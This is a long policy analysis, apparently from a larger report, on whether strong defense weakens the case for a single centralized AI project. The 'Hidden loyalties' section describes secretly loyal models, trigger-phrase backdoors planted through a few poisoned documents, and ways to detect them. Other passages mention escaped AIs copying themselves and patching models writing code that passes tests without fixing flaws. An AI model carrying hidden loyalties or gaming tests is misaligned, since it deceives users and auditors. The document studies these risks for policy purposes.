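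### Fusion research and the danger of choosing one design

Some critics of centralization cite nuclear fusion as a warning. In the 1960s, many groups were trying different ways to get energy from fusion. According to these critics, supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, then won the competition for government money for about half a century, arguing that the machines mainly needed to be bigger. The critics say that other designs got little funding and progress became very slow.

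Others reply that fusion was very hard. Researchers didn't yet have good enough magnets, electronics or manufacturing methods, and the field may have centralized because fusion was hard rather than the other way round. The recent boom in private fusion companies doesn't settle the matter. Better magnets made it possible to build tokamaks with private funding, which suggests that materials had been an important obstacle. But there might be a much better design that nobody found because nobody would pay to look for it.

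In AI, the example is more worrying for alignment than for capabilities. Developers already have an effective way to make models more capable, so a single project might lose little by concentrating on it. But nobody has an alignment method that they know will work on systems much smarter than people, and choosing the wrong one early could be disastrous. People who want AI to advance more slowly might even welcome having fewer new ideas about capabilities, but the same management would probably slow alignment research too.

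Bureaucracy could also waste the merged project's money and time. In the example with four companies, the single project's costs could rise by 78 percent before it became more expensive than the four companies combined, but it has much less room for delay. Two teams with the same chips can progress at very different speeds, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about what to try and when to stop. If the merged project makes these decisions slowly, competitors in other countries will catch up, even if the project saves money.

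### The falling cost of catching up

The case for a natural monopoly is strongest for the best model and weakens as that model ages. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the spending goes toward finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer could get the same result for a fraction of the cost. The competitor might read the leader's papers, hear rumors, or train on the leader's outputs.

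If followers can skip experiments, they should be able to spend a larger share of their computing budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the accounts of two Chinese companies. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing power for research and development and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. MiniMax spent about 23 percent of this on final training runs, but Z.ai spent only 12 percent, close to OpenAI's 10 percent. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which is fair for a sample of three companies.

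Still, what only one company can do this year usually becomes common fairly soon. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. If trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Open-weight models also usually match the best closed models within a year.

If competitors can catch up cheaply, a monopolist can't charge as much, because many customers will accept a slightly older model at a much lower price. Cheap catching up also limits how far efficiency can justify a single project, which in the sense used here requires banning everyone else from frontier training. If sharing one model were so much cheaper, customers and investors would tend to abandon the other developers anyway, and the ban would be needed only to stop those who still wanted to compete.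 Saving money isn't a good reason to stop them, though there may be others.

### Concentration that nobody chose

Economies of scale might leave the world with one or two developers even if no government merges them. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of an early version of Korinek and Vipra's work, warned that the market for the most advanced models could become extremely concentrated because of the cost of computing power and the amount of data required.

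*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) adds a mechanism that doesn't depend on the cost of training. A model with more users produces more data about what people want, which the developer uses to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. In the paper's mathematical model, the industry tends toward monopoly once this feedback is strong enough relative to how quickly old data lose value. The feedback was weak when developers trained mostly on public text, but it becomes stronger as they rely more on users' ratings and on data that their own models generate.

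So far the industry has become more competitive. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and competition was so intense that many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. Amazon's entry this month with Ergo supports their view.

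The amount of computing power a developer needs to compete keeps growing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic has signed $630 billion in contracts for computing infrastructure and can't cancel about 70 percent of that amount. A newcomer would have to make commitments of a similar size before it had any customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied American developers together probably still used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so others have plenty of chips. But it expects that the leading developers' share may become much larger.

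Some people conclude that a government should create a single project now, while it can still design the project well, because the industry will end up with one anyway. Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't show that a monopoly is desirable. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* recommends a tax on data or a duty to share it, to keep the monopoly from forming. A government that expects concentration has time to try such measures first.

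### Why strong defense makes no difference

Training a model twice costs the same whether or not hackers and terrorists can beat defenders. Strong defense might make it a little cheaper for each company to guard its weights, but guarding them is a small part of the total cost. The argument from economies of scale therefore still holds in a world where defense has the advantage.

The argument from economies of scale does not need attack to beat defense, because it is not mainly about security, but that does not make it a strong argument for centralization. The $31.8 billion a year in the example is a lot of money, but it is less than 2 percent of the $1.8 to 2 trillion at which Tully expected investors to value Anthropic alone. A society that preferred to have several developers could afford the duplication.

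## Whether strong defense itself depends on coordination

Several arguments for a single project weaken in a defense-favoring world, but somebody may have to build that world first. People have to invent vaccines, repair software and watch for AI systems that have escaped, and many more people have to use what they produce. If only a single project could organize all this, the case for centralization would return by another route:

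1. Strong defense against AI-enabled attacks doesn't appear by itself.
2. Building it takes many organizations acting together, while an attacker can act alone.
3. Separate AI developers can't bring those organizations together.
4. So a world that wants strong defense needs a single project.

The premise that strong defense depends on coordination has some support. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that exploiting existing weaknesses usually takes less coordination and planning than comprehensive defense. But the organizations that have to coordinate are mostly hospitals, software companies and makers of DNA, and merging the AI developers would not bring these organizations any closer together.

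### How separate efforts add up

Defense is often a public good, meaning it protects people whether or not they helped provide it. This tempts everyone to free ride, or leave the work to others. The damage from free riding depends on how people's efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to computer security.

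Suppose three builders defend a city and put in 2, 5 and 9 units of work. In the *total effort* case, they all strengthen the same wall, so the city gets the benefit of 16 units. In the *weakest link* case, each builds one section and the enemy attacks the lowest, so the city is only as safe as 2 units can make it. In the case Hirshleifer called *best shot*, each builds a separate wall around the whole city and only the highest matters, so the city gets the benefit of 9 units.

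Adding builders makes the city safer when its safety depends on their total effort, because at least one of them is more likely to be able to do the work cheaply. When safety depends on the weakest link, adding builders makes the city less safe, because at least one is more likely to find the work expensive and do little.

People free ride most in a best-shot case, where one good contribution is enough for everyone. In a weakest-link case they have more reason to do their share, since nobody else can make up for them. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this prediction. A best-shot defense therefore mainly needs someone to pay for it, while a weakest-link defense needs everyone to contribute, including people who don't care much about the danger.

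Varian shows how the law can deal with those people. A court sets a standard of care, and if the system fails, anyone who fell short of the standard pays for the others' losses. Each party then has a reason to meet the standard as long as the others do, and they can all remain separate.

### Which defenses need everyone

Most real defenses combine these cases, because inventing a protection and using it are different jobs:

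| Defense | How efforts combine | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a vaccine | Best shot | Money for a few good laboratories |
| Vaccinating people | Total effort | Many people, but not everyone |
| Writing a fix for a software flaw | Best shot | One skilled team for each program |
| Installing the fix | Mostly total effort | Staff at a great many organizations |
| Screening orders for DNA | Weakest link | Every supplier |
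| Noticing an escaped AI | Best shot | One good observer who can warn the rest |
| Shutting down its copies | Weakest link | Every data center that could run them |

DNA screening is the clearest case of a defense that needs every supplier to take part. Some companies make DNA to order, and they can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. If nine out of ten companies check, a terrorist can order from the tenth. A government can require screening from every supplier in its own country, but a terrorist could still order from a country that doesn't require it. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) offers some hope for such cases by showing mathematically that when the lowest contributions matter most, separate parties can set up arrangements that leave them all better off and that each has a reason to keep to.

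The rogue AI case in the table best supports the challenge. Before an AI escapes, only its developer can easily watch it, so the least watchful developer is the weakest link. A single project would leave only one place to watch. But once the AI had copied itself to rented computers around the world, the project would depend on the companies that own those computers, like everyone else.

### Building defenses without a center

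In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a way to get strong defense without central control. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't give more power to a central authority. He calls this d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, and others call it defensive accelerationism.

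In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) illustrates the idea with a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has helped stop two earlier outbreaks. A day after scientists identify the new virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most people do nothing special and rely on filtered indoor air. About 60 percent put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Because the filters have already slowed the virus, this is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

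The defenses in the story can succeed even if 40 percent of people ignore the advice, because most of those defenses depend on total effort. But the story is fiction, and a virus that spread faster might require many more people to cooperate.

Buterin thinks defense and decentralization support each other, because when attack is easy, people eventually accept the rule of whoever can protect them. He also warns that central authorities can cause the danger themselves, and mentions that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic.

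His approach still needs a lot of coordination. Nobody can charge much for a vaccine recipe that anyone may copy, so he wants better ways to fund public goods. He also concedes that the world may not have time to build all these defenses, because superintelligence could arrive within a few years. He would therefore make people liable for damage AI does, including the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into.

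If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed permission every week. The permission would cover all the chips or none, so no army or favored company could keep using its chips while others had to stop.

This scheme involves a lot of central control, even though its proposer distrusts such control. Any one of the three bodies could halt the world's AI by refusing to sign. But the scheme gives nobody the right to build AI that others may not, so it is closer to the treaties that would slow everyone down than to a single project.

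### How the balance changes as both sides invest

AI will help attackers and defenders do more of what they already do. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when both sides invest more, this can benefit attackers at first and defenders later.

One of their examples is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D of them at random. On average, the attacker has A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defender has missed. If the program has 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 usable ones when each side finds 10, and 25 when each finds 50. When each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, because the defender has missed only 10.

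On land, too, a wall along a whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, since an invader can go around the half wall. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect this pattern everywhere, and they think missile defense is probably an exception.

Their software model counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone also has to fix it. The last column below extends their formula to a defender that fixes only half of what it finds:

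| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Left for the attacker if the defender fixes them all | Left for the attacker if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 21 | 45.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When half the flaws go unfixed, better searching always helps the attacker. It eventually shifts the balance toward defense only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find.

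AI has quickly moved both sides down this table. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. If both sides found those shares of the flaws in a real program with 100 flaws, the attacker's supply would fall from 16 to about 13 if the defender fixed every flaw it found, but rise from 18 to about 49 if it fixed half of them.

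Two things could change this result. If both sides use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But programmers keep creating new flaws as they add code, and defenders have to find them faster than programmers create them.

The model also treats everyone who wants to fix the software as a single defender. This assumes some coordination, because a company that finds a flaw in someone else's program has to tell whoever can repair it, but the organizations that find flaws don't have to merge.

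### The time before a capability spreads

Defenders do better if they can use a new capability before attackers get it. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the period between when the most advanced models can do something dangerous, or clearly soon will, and when almost anyone can get a model that does it.

The buffer eventually ends because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model rises. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. To show why a permanent ban would be so intrusive, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary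 soil contains a little uranium.

A single project would face the same problem. To keep a given ability away from terrorists, it would have to stop rival frontier developers from building AI with that ability and, a few years later, stop much smaller groups too.

Toner would rather lengthen the buffer and use it to prepare. Developers can delay the release of open models a little, and better tests can detect a dangerous ability sooner. In the meantime, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, stockpile masks, and pay for vaccines that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats such preparation as necessary alongside restrictions on AI itself.

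She doesn't promise that this will work. She thinks our chances are poor if AI advances so fast that several new threats appear within a few years, and she is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that try to take over.

A single worldwide project could make the buffer longer, because no rival would release a similar model. A Western project could extend it only until Chinese developers caught up. But a longer buffer is useful only if defenders have the people and money to use it, and events in 2026 tested whether they did.

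### Patching software in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, so they could look for flaws in their own software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. The program used an adaptation buffer much as Toner had suggested, but it had only about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model that was also good at hacking, in August.

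Large companies seem to have made good use of the time. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was repairing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026. It attributed the high number to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

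Open-source software, which anyone may use and which is often maintained by only a few volunteers, has done much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and keeps a public record of the results. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that seven months after the program began, this record listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4 percent, far below the 50 percent that defenders would need in the extended formula. VulnCheck, the security firm behind these figures, found that the gap was growing. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic's record gained nearly 12,000 possible flaws after the start of September but only 15 fixes.

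The true rate is probably higher than 4 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the record omits all the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Some open-source fixes never get a public notice either, and maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Still, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the lack of fixes odd as early as June. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers were closer behind than Anthropic assumed.

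The shortage is mostly of skilled people. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible software flaws to check and had checked only about 6,000 by hand. The software's maintainers then have to check them again. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe security flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

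AI may eventually write the fixes as well, but it wasn't reliable at this in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers concluded that highly automated patching was more likely to break something or hide a flaw than to fix one. Six hard cases are too few to settle the matter, and developers have released better models since.

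Even a good security update doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many firms neglect security because so far few attackers have targeted them. Murphy and Stone expect more attackers to do so as AI makes attacks cheaper.

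So far, attackers haven't overwhelmed anyone on the scale that some people feared. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that over 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent. Because the number of flaws doubled, that steady share means attackers exploited about twice as many. The share is lower for flaws credited to Anthropic, with only 2 out of 442 known to have been used in attacks. Both shares may rise, since attackers sometimes take months to use a flaw.

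A merged developer would probably have had the same problem. Finding flaws was the part AI companies could do, and they were already doing it faster than anyone could keep up. Competition didn't prevent early access either, since OpenAI started a similar program, Project Daybreak, in June.

### Why biology is harder

Biological defense is in a worse state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that finds attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

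Having the best AI may not be enough to protect people. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. So a single project years ahead of everyone else could still fail to stop an epidemic.

Also, unlike the search for flaws in a program, the search for dangerous viruses may never end, so defenders who tried to prepare a separate vaccine for each one might never catch up. But viruses spread between people in only a few ways, and Buterin considers the air the most important. Filters and masks work against viruses that nobody has designed yet, so they might give defenders the complete coverage they need in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Equipping schools, offices and trains would be expensive, but it wouldn't require restricting who can train AI.

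Biological defense depends on AI developers in one way. A terrorist who wants help with a virus will use the least protected model that is good enough, so the developers' safeguards only work as well as those on that model. Merging all the world's developers, or binding them all to one safety rule, would solve this for a while, but neither is likely soon. If only the American developers merged, the terrorist could still use Chinese open models.

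### Covering every threat

A common objection to relying on defense is that defenders must stop every attack, because an attacker can choose one they haven't prepared for. In Scher's example, defenders with a 90 percent chance of stopping each of ten deadly technologies have only a 35 percent chance of stopping all ten.

That calculation includes only one barrier against each threat. Defenders can have several layers of protection, which is one of the advantages on Lohn's list. Suppose each attack must pass three independent barriers, such as DNA screening, early detection and air filters, and each barrier stops 70 percent of attempts. Then 97.3 percent of attacks fail, and the chance of stopping all ten rises to 76 percent. A 24 percent chance of catastrophe is still terrible, and real barriers may fail together. But adding or strengthening barriers is more promising than trying to guess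 which weapon will come next.

Defenders can also make attackers give up. In Varian's model, each side compares the cost of a little more effort with what it could win or lose, and the side with the lower ratio of cost to stakes prevails. Suppose a unit of protection costs a hospital $100,000 and a successful attack would cost it $10 million, a ratio of 1 percent. A criminal gang pays $50,000 for a unit of hacking and hopes to gain $1 million, a ratio of 5 percent, so the gang gives up.

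If AI cuts the gang's cost to $5,000, the gang's ratio falls to 0.5 percent. The gang then keeps attacking, and the hospital has to spend as much as it can. But if the law made the hospital pay for its patients' losses too, the hospital would stand to lose perhaps $40 million. The hospital's ratio would fall to 0.25 percent, and the gang would give up again. This is a good reason for the kind of liability Buterin proposes. Liability works less well against terrorists, who may value destruction so highly that no realistic defense would discourage them.

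### What defenders need from AI developers

Early access is the one thing defenders can get only from AI developers. A single worldwide project could guarantee it if it chose to share its models with defenders. When there are several developers, the head start one company gives defenders ends once a less patient rival releases a similar model. A rule could prevent this among the companies it covered, for instance by requiring them to give hospitals, software makers and vaccine laboratories several months of access before a general release. Anthropic has already moved toward wider access without such a rule. Todd reported in October, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, that the company had merged its programs for defenders into three levels of access.

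Money and people don't depend on who trains the models. When Glasswing launched, Anthropic offered $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), a Chinese news report. If a skilled engineer costs $200,000 a year, $4 million would pay for 20 of them for a year. Half of the $104 million total would pay for 260, although credits cost Anthropic less than cash would. Those engineers could work for the open-source projects themselves, and either a government or an AI company could pay them.

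## What a single project costs when defense is strong

Strong defense may not protect people from the single project itself, especially if the project runs the defenses. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, guess that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because they fear that one body would gain too much power. They stress that they are very unsure.

### How a single project would gain power

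A single project is dangerous partly because it removes rivals. AI companies have the skill to notice when a competitor abuses its models, and a reason to tell people about it. After a merger, nearly everyone in the West with that skill would work for the organization they might need to expose.

The public would also have worse AI. Competing companies have to sell good models soon and at a low price, but a single project could keep its best model to itself. Hadshar and Davidson think this would matter far more than losing access to the best chatbot would today, because future AI could give those who have it enormous advantages over everyone else.

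A single project would probably also be closer to the government. The White House can involve itself more deeply in one project than in several, because there is only one president. This closeness would give the project access to the state's other resources, but it would also make the state less able to supervise the project independently. An official who doubted the project's claims about its AI would have no other Western developer to ask.

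A single project makes a coup easier. A dictator normally needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse to obey, but AI could replace them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and then filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of it.

In *AI centralization and the one ring* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt worries about well-meaning people as well as would-be dictators. He compares a project that gets far ahead of everyone else to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over the world and corrupts them. He thinks people behave well partly because others reward good behavior and punish bad behavior. A project that no longer needs customers or allies escapes much of this pressure. Its staff may hide bad news from its leaders, and ruthless people will try hard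 to take charge of it. Even leaders who intend to share their power later will always have a reason to wait, because keeping it leaves their options open.

Cotton-Barratt also objects to the power itself, however kindly the project uses it, because a slave with a kind master is still a slave. His essay is deliberately one-sided, and he accepts that a single project might still be the best option available. But he thinks even three projects would be much less worrying than one, because two could punish the third for behaving badly, though they could also collude.

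### Hidden loyalties

The people who run a project could also make its models secretly loyal to them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, an ICML 2026 position paper, describes models that serve a particular person, company or state without the knowledge of users or auditors. Simple versions already exist in open-weight models and can escape audits that look only at the model's answers. The paper also mentions a released frontier model that looked up one individual's views before answering some political questions.

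A more sophisticated model would scheme for its master in many situations without needing a trigger phrase. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think current models aren't capable enough to do this, but that models may soon be. A cruder backdoor that does need a trigger phrase is surprisingly easy to plant. They cite research from Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough, even for a model with 13 billion weights. The director of a project could add such documents to the training data without having to hide them from anyone.

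Having several developers makes hidden loyalties easier to find. As *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) points out, someone who has tampered with Anthropic's model probably hasn't also tampered with OpenAI's and Google's. A government that distrusts one of these models can give all three the same task and look for differences. This works less well for detecting misaligned goals, which rival companies' models are more likely to share.

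Suppose each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of having a secretly loyal model. With three developers, the chance that at least one model is secretly loyal rises to 14 percent, but the chance that all three are is only 1 in 8,000, so there will almost certainly be an honest model to check the others against. With a single project, there is a 5 percent chance that no honest model of the same quality exists. The advantage of having three developers would mostly disappear if one country had spies in all of them.

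A single project could use other checks. The post estimates that only about 25 people are powerful and well placed enough to be a high priority, so auditors could test the AIs for loyalty to each of them. Auditors could also read the instructions that staff give to AIs that do AI research, since a plotter would probably need those AIs' help. But the post's main concern is company leaders and governments, who would appoint the auditors in a merged project.

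### Mistakes that nobody corrects

A single project could do a lot of harm even if nobody abused it. Buterin, who distrusts central authority, points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Scientists who disagreed could at least say so, and people who believed them could buy air filters. If a single project misjudged the safety of its training method, outside researchers might suspect a mistake but would have no comparable model to try other methods on.

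Competition corrects some mistakes, because customers leave a company whose AI serves them badly. A single project can ignore dissatisfied customers, so it has to find another way to learn what people want and then choose to act on it.

Moral mistakes could be the hardest to correct. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, where people must defend their views against opponents, and a ruler without rivals can avoid such debate. He also expects that future rulers could choose the values of the AIs they create, and perhaps of people's children. Most of the population might then sincerely support the regime, and nobody would be left to point out what was wrong with it.

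Several developers can make the same mistake, and some mistakes leave no chance to learn from them. A second developer helps most with mistakes that are serious but survivable, which should be more common when defense is strong.

### Who holds the defenses

Strong defense could make a single project less dangerous or more dangerous. Buterin wants defense like that of democratic Switzerland, which he contrasts with the castles of medieval lords. The castles were purely defensive, but they protected the lords from their own peasants as well as from other lords.

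In the better case, citizens and other countries have their own defenses, which protect them from a single project as well as from terrorists. An air filter works no matter who runs the AI project. A city that can secure its own computers is harder to blackmail, and a country whose submarines can survive a first strike can refuse the project's demands.

But many defenses need constant updates, and the best updates might come from the project. If people can't maintain their defenses without the project, owning them doesn't protect people from it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a 2028 in which Chinese intelligence corrupts a popular AI coding agent so that it leaves subtle flaws in American software. The company discovers this after nine months, when nobody can tell safe code from unsafe code. In their story, a handful of agents write most of the country's code. If one project supplied all of them,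 its director could corrupt them without having to break in.

In the worse case, the project or its government owns the important defenses. A missile shield protects only its owner's capital. A surveillance system that can find someone growing a virus in a garage can also find someone organizing a strike. Strong defense helps a legitimate government resist a coup, but if the project's leaders seized power anyway, it would also help them keep it, because their opponents would have to attack well-defended data centers and ministries to take it back.

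Strong defense could also make a tyranny last longer. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone found a way past them, but MacAskill thinks future technology might make the advantage permanent, in which case the first division of power could last indefinitely. Rulers could secure their position in stages, using ten safe years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. Cutting a regime's yearly chance of falling from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would raise its average lifespan from 20 years to 200.

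If several countries have strong defenses, none of them can conquer the rest, so a worldwide dictatorship becomes less likely. But the people inside each country might be no freer. George Orwell expected something like this from nuclear weapons, which make a country hard to conquer even though they aren't defensive. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, a newspaper essay from October 1945, he predicted that two or three huge states would be unable to defeat each other and would keep ruling the world between them, while their subjects lost all power to revolt.

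### Cheap weapons and ordinary people

Orwell thought that ordinary people do better when the most important weapon is cheap. Tanks and bombers favor governments because only a large industrial state can build them. But almost anyone could make or buy a musket, and he credited muskets with making the American and French revolutions possible.

The commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* who praised peasants for shooting knights also argues that being useful to rulers is no substitute for being able to hurt them, since even a slave can be useful by mining diamonds. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect the regime from foreigners, but North Korean citizens have no way to threaten the regime. On this view, cheap weapons that nobody can stop are good, and strong defense is bad for democracy. Orwell's rule has the same implication, because he wrote that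 a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it," and a good defense is such an answer.

The reply is that cheap weapons also arm reckless people. A musket fires one shot at a time, so a revolution needed thousands of supporters, whereas one person could release an engineered virus without persuading anyone. Orwell recalled a wartime rumor that some "lonely lunatic in a laboratory" might soon be able to blow up civilization, and the post argues for a monopoly to prevent a similar danger.

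The reply seems right about weapons of mass destruction. A virus is also a terrible way to hold a government to account, because it would kill the citizens too. But the commenter's worry about leverage remains. Strikes won't frighten rulers much if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and elections are only useful if the losers leave office. Being able to buy good AI from someone else gives people leverage without anyone threatening mass murder, and a single project would remove that option.

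### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

A single project might make a catastrophe less likely and a tyranny more likely. Let ΔC be the fall in the probability of catastrophe, ΔT the rise in the probability of tyranny, and L_C and L_T how bad each would be. Centralizing is worthwhile only if

ΔC × L_C > ΔT × L_T.

Hadshar and Davidson discuss this trade-off but say they haven't modeled it. The numbers below are invented, and they treat a catastrophe and a tyranny as equally bad:

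| Situation | Catastrophe risk: several developers → single project | Tyranny risk: several developers → single project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack is strong | 20% → 8% | 2% → 7% | Single project |
| Defense is strong, tyranny risk unchanged | 6% → 4% | 2% → 7% | Several developers |
| Defense is strong and widely held | 6% → 4% | 1% → 2% | Single project |
| Defense is strong and the project holds it | 6% → 4% | 2% → 10% | Several developers |

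When attack is strong, a single project lowers the risk of catastrophe by 12 percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by 5, so it is worthwhile. When defense is strong, the project lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 2 points, because defenders stop most attacks no matter who trains the AI. The added risk of tyranny can stay at 5 points, since vaccines and secure software don't stop a president from misusing a monopoly on AI. It can rise to 8 if the project controls the defenses. If citizens and other countries control them, the added risk might be only 1 point, which would make the project worthwhile again, but only slightly.

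In the second row, the single project would be the better choice for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is more than 2.5 times as bad as a tyranny, which isn't an extreme view if the catastrophe is human extinction. But if strong defense makes a tyranny last ten times as long, the tyranny becomes much worse. The single project's benefit would shrink less if most of the catastrophe risk came from a misaligned AI that no rival could contain, because defenses against human attackers might do little to stop it.

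### Whether a project could be kept in check

Supporters of centralization can reply that the risk of tyranny depends on how governments design the project. They could limit its legal powers, for example by forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media, and require it to share its models. Hadshar and Davidson agree that design matters a lot, possibly more than the number of projects. But they object that these limits would be policies, and a powerful project might ignore them or persuade the government to drop them. A company with rivals, by contrast, has to serve its customers to survive. They hadn't seen a plan that convinced them. However, regulating several developers also takes a competent and honest government, so a country that couldn't control a single project might not regulate five companies well either.

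The forum post also replies that even selfish rulers would probably treat people well, because with advanced AI a good life would take so few resources to provide that a little generosity from a few of them would be enough for everyone. The commenter answers that many people enjoy dominating others more than they enjoy being generous. People would also keep that good life only as long as the rulers wanted them to.

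Supporters also argue that power will become concentrated anyway. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says it is more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead as AI speeds up AI development. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that one company ends up alone at the front, with the same risks as a planned single project. Centralizing then changes the outcome only in the other 40 percent of cases, so its benefit and its harm both shrink by 60 percent. In the second row of the table, the benefit falls from 2 points to 0.8 and the harm falls from 5 points to 2, so having several developers is still better.

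The argument works if a planned project would be safer than a company that won by accident. If the accidental monopoly carried a 12 percent risk of tyranny, the average risk without a merger would be 8 percent, and a planned project at 7 percent would be an improvement. But Hadshar and Davidson don't think a single project is inevitable, partly because the government can get the AI it needs for national security through defense contracts, as it does with other technology. A national project would also start out as part of the government, which a company that pulled ahead by itself would at least not control at first.

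## Regulated competition in place of a single project

A country that finds a single project too dangerous still has to deal with careless developers. The main alternative is regulated competition, in which several frontier developers work under binding common safety rules. To replace a single project, the rules would have to set a minimum standard of safety, limit risky training runs, require joint release decisions, let all the developers slow down together, and provide funding for defense.

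The laws in force in December 2026 do part of the first job and very little of the rest:

| Job | Rule for several developers | What the rule needs | Does it exist in December 2026? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common safety floor | Every developer takes the same basic precautions, and outsiders check | Clear standards, and auditors who don't depend on the company | Partly. Some US states and the EU require safety plans or risk controls, and Illinois will require audits from 2028 | The standard is too low, or companies write their own |
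| Limit on risky training runs | Developers need a license to train above a certain size or capability | A record of who has AI chips and what they do with them | No. The EU requires notice of large models but not permission | Better methods make small runs dangerous, or someone trains in secret |
| Joint release decisions | A regulator or panel must approve the most capable models | Good tests and a legal power to say no | Not in the US. The EU can order a model off its own market | Foreign developers publish similar weights, or politicians favor one company |
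| Shared brake | Agreed warning signs trigger a pause for everyone | Inspectors, and someone with the authority to declare a pause | No | One developer keeps going, or the signs appear too late |
| Funding for defense | Frontier developers pay a levy for software repairs, vaccines and air filters | A tax law and a competent body to spend the money | No levy. Companies donate what they choose | Defenders can't find enough skilled people to hire |

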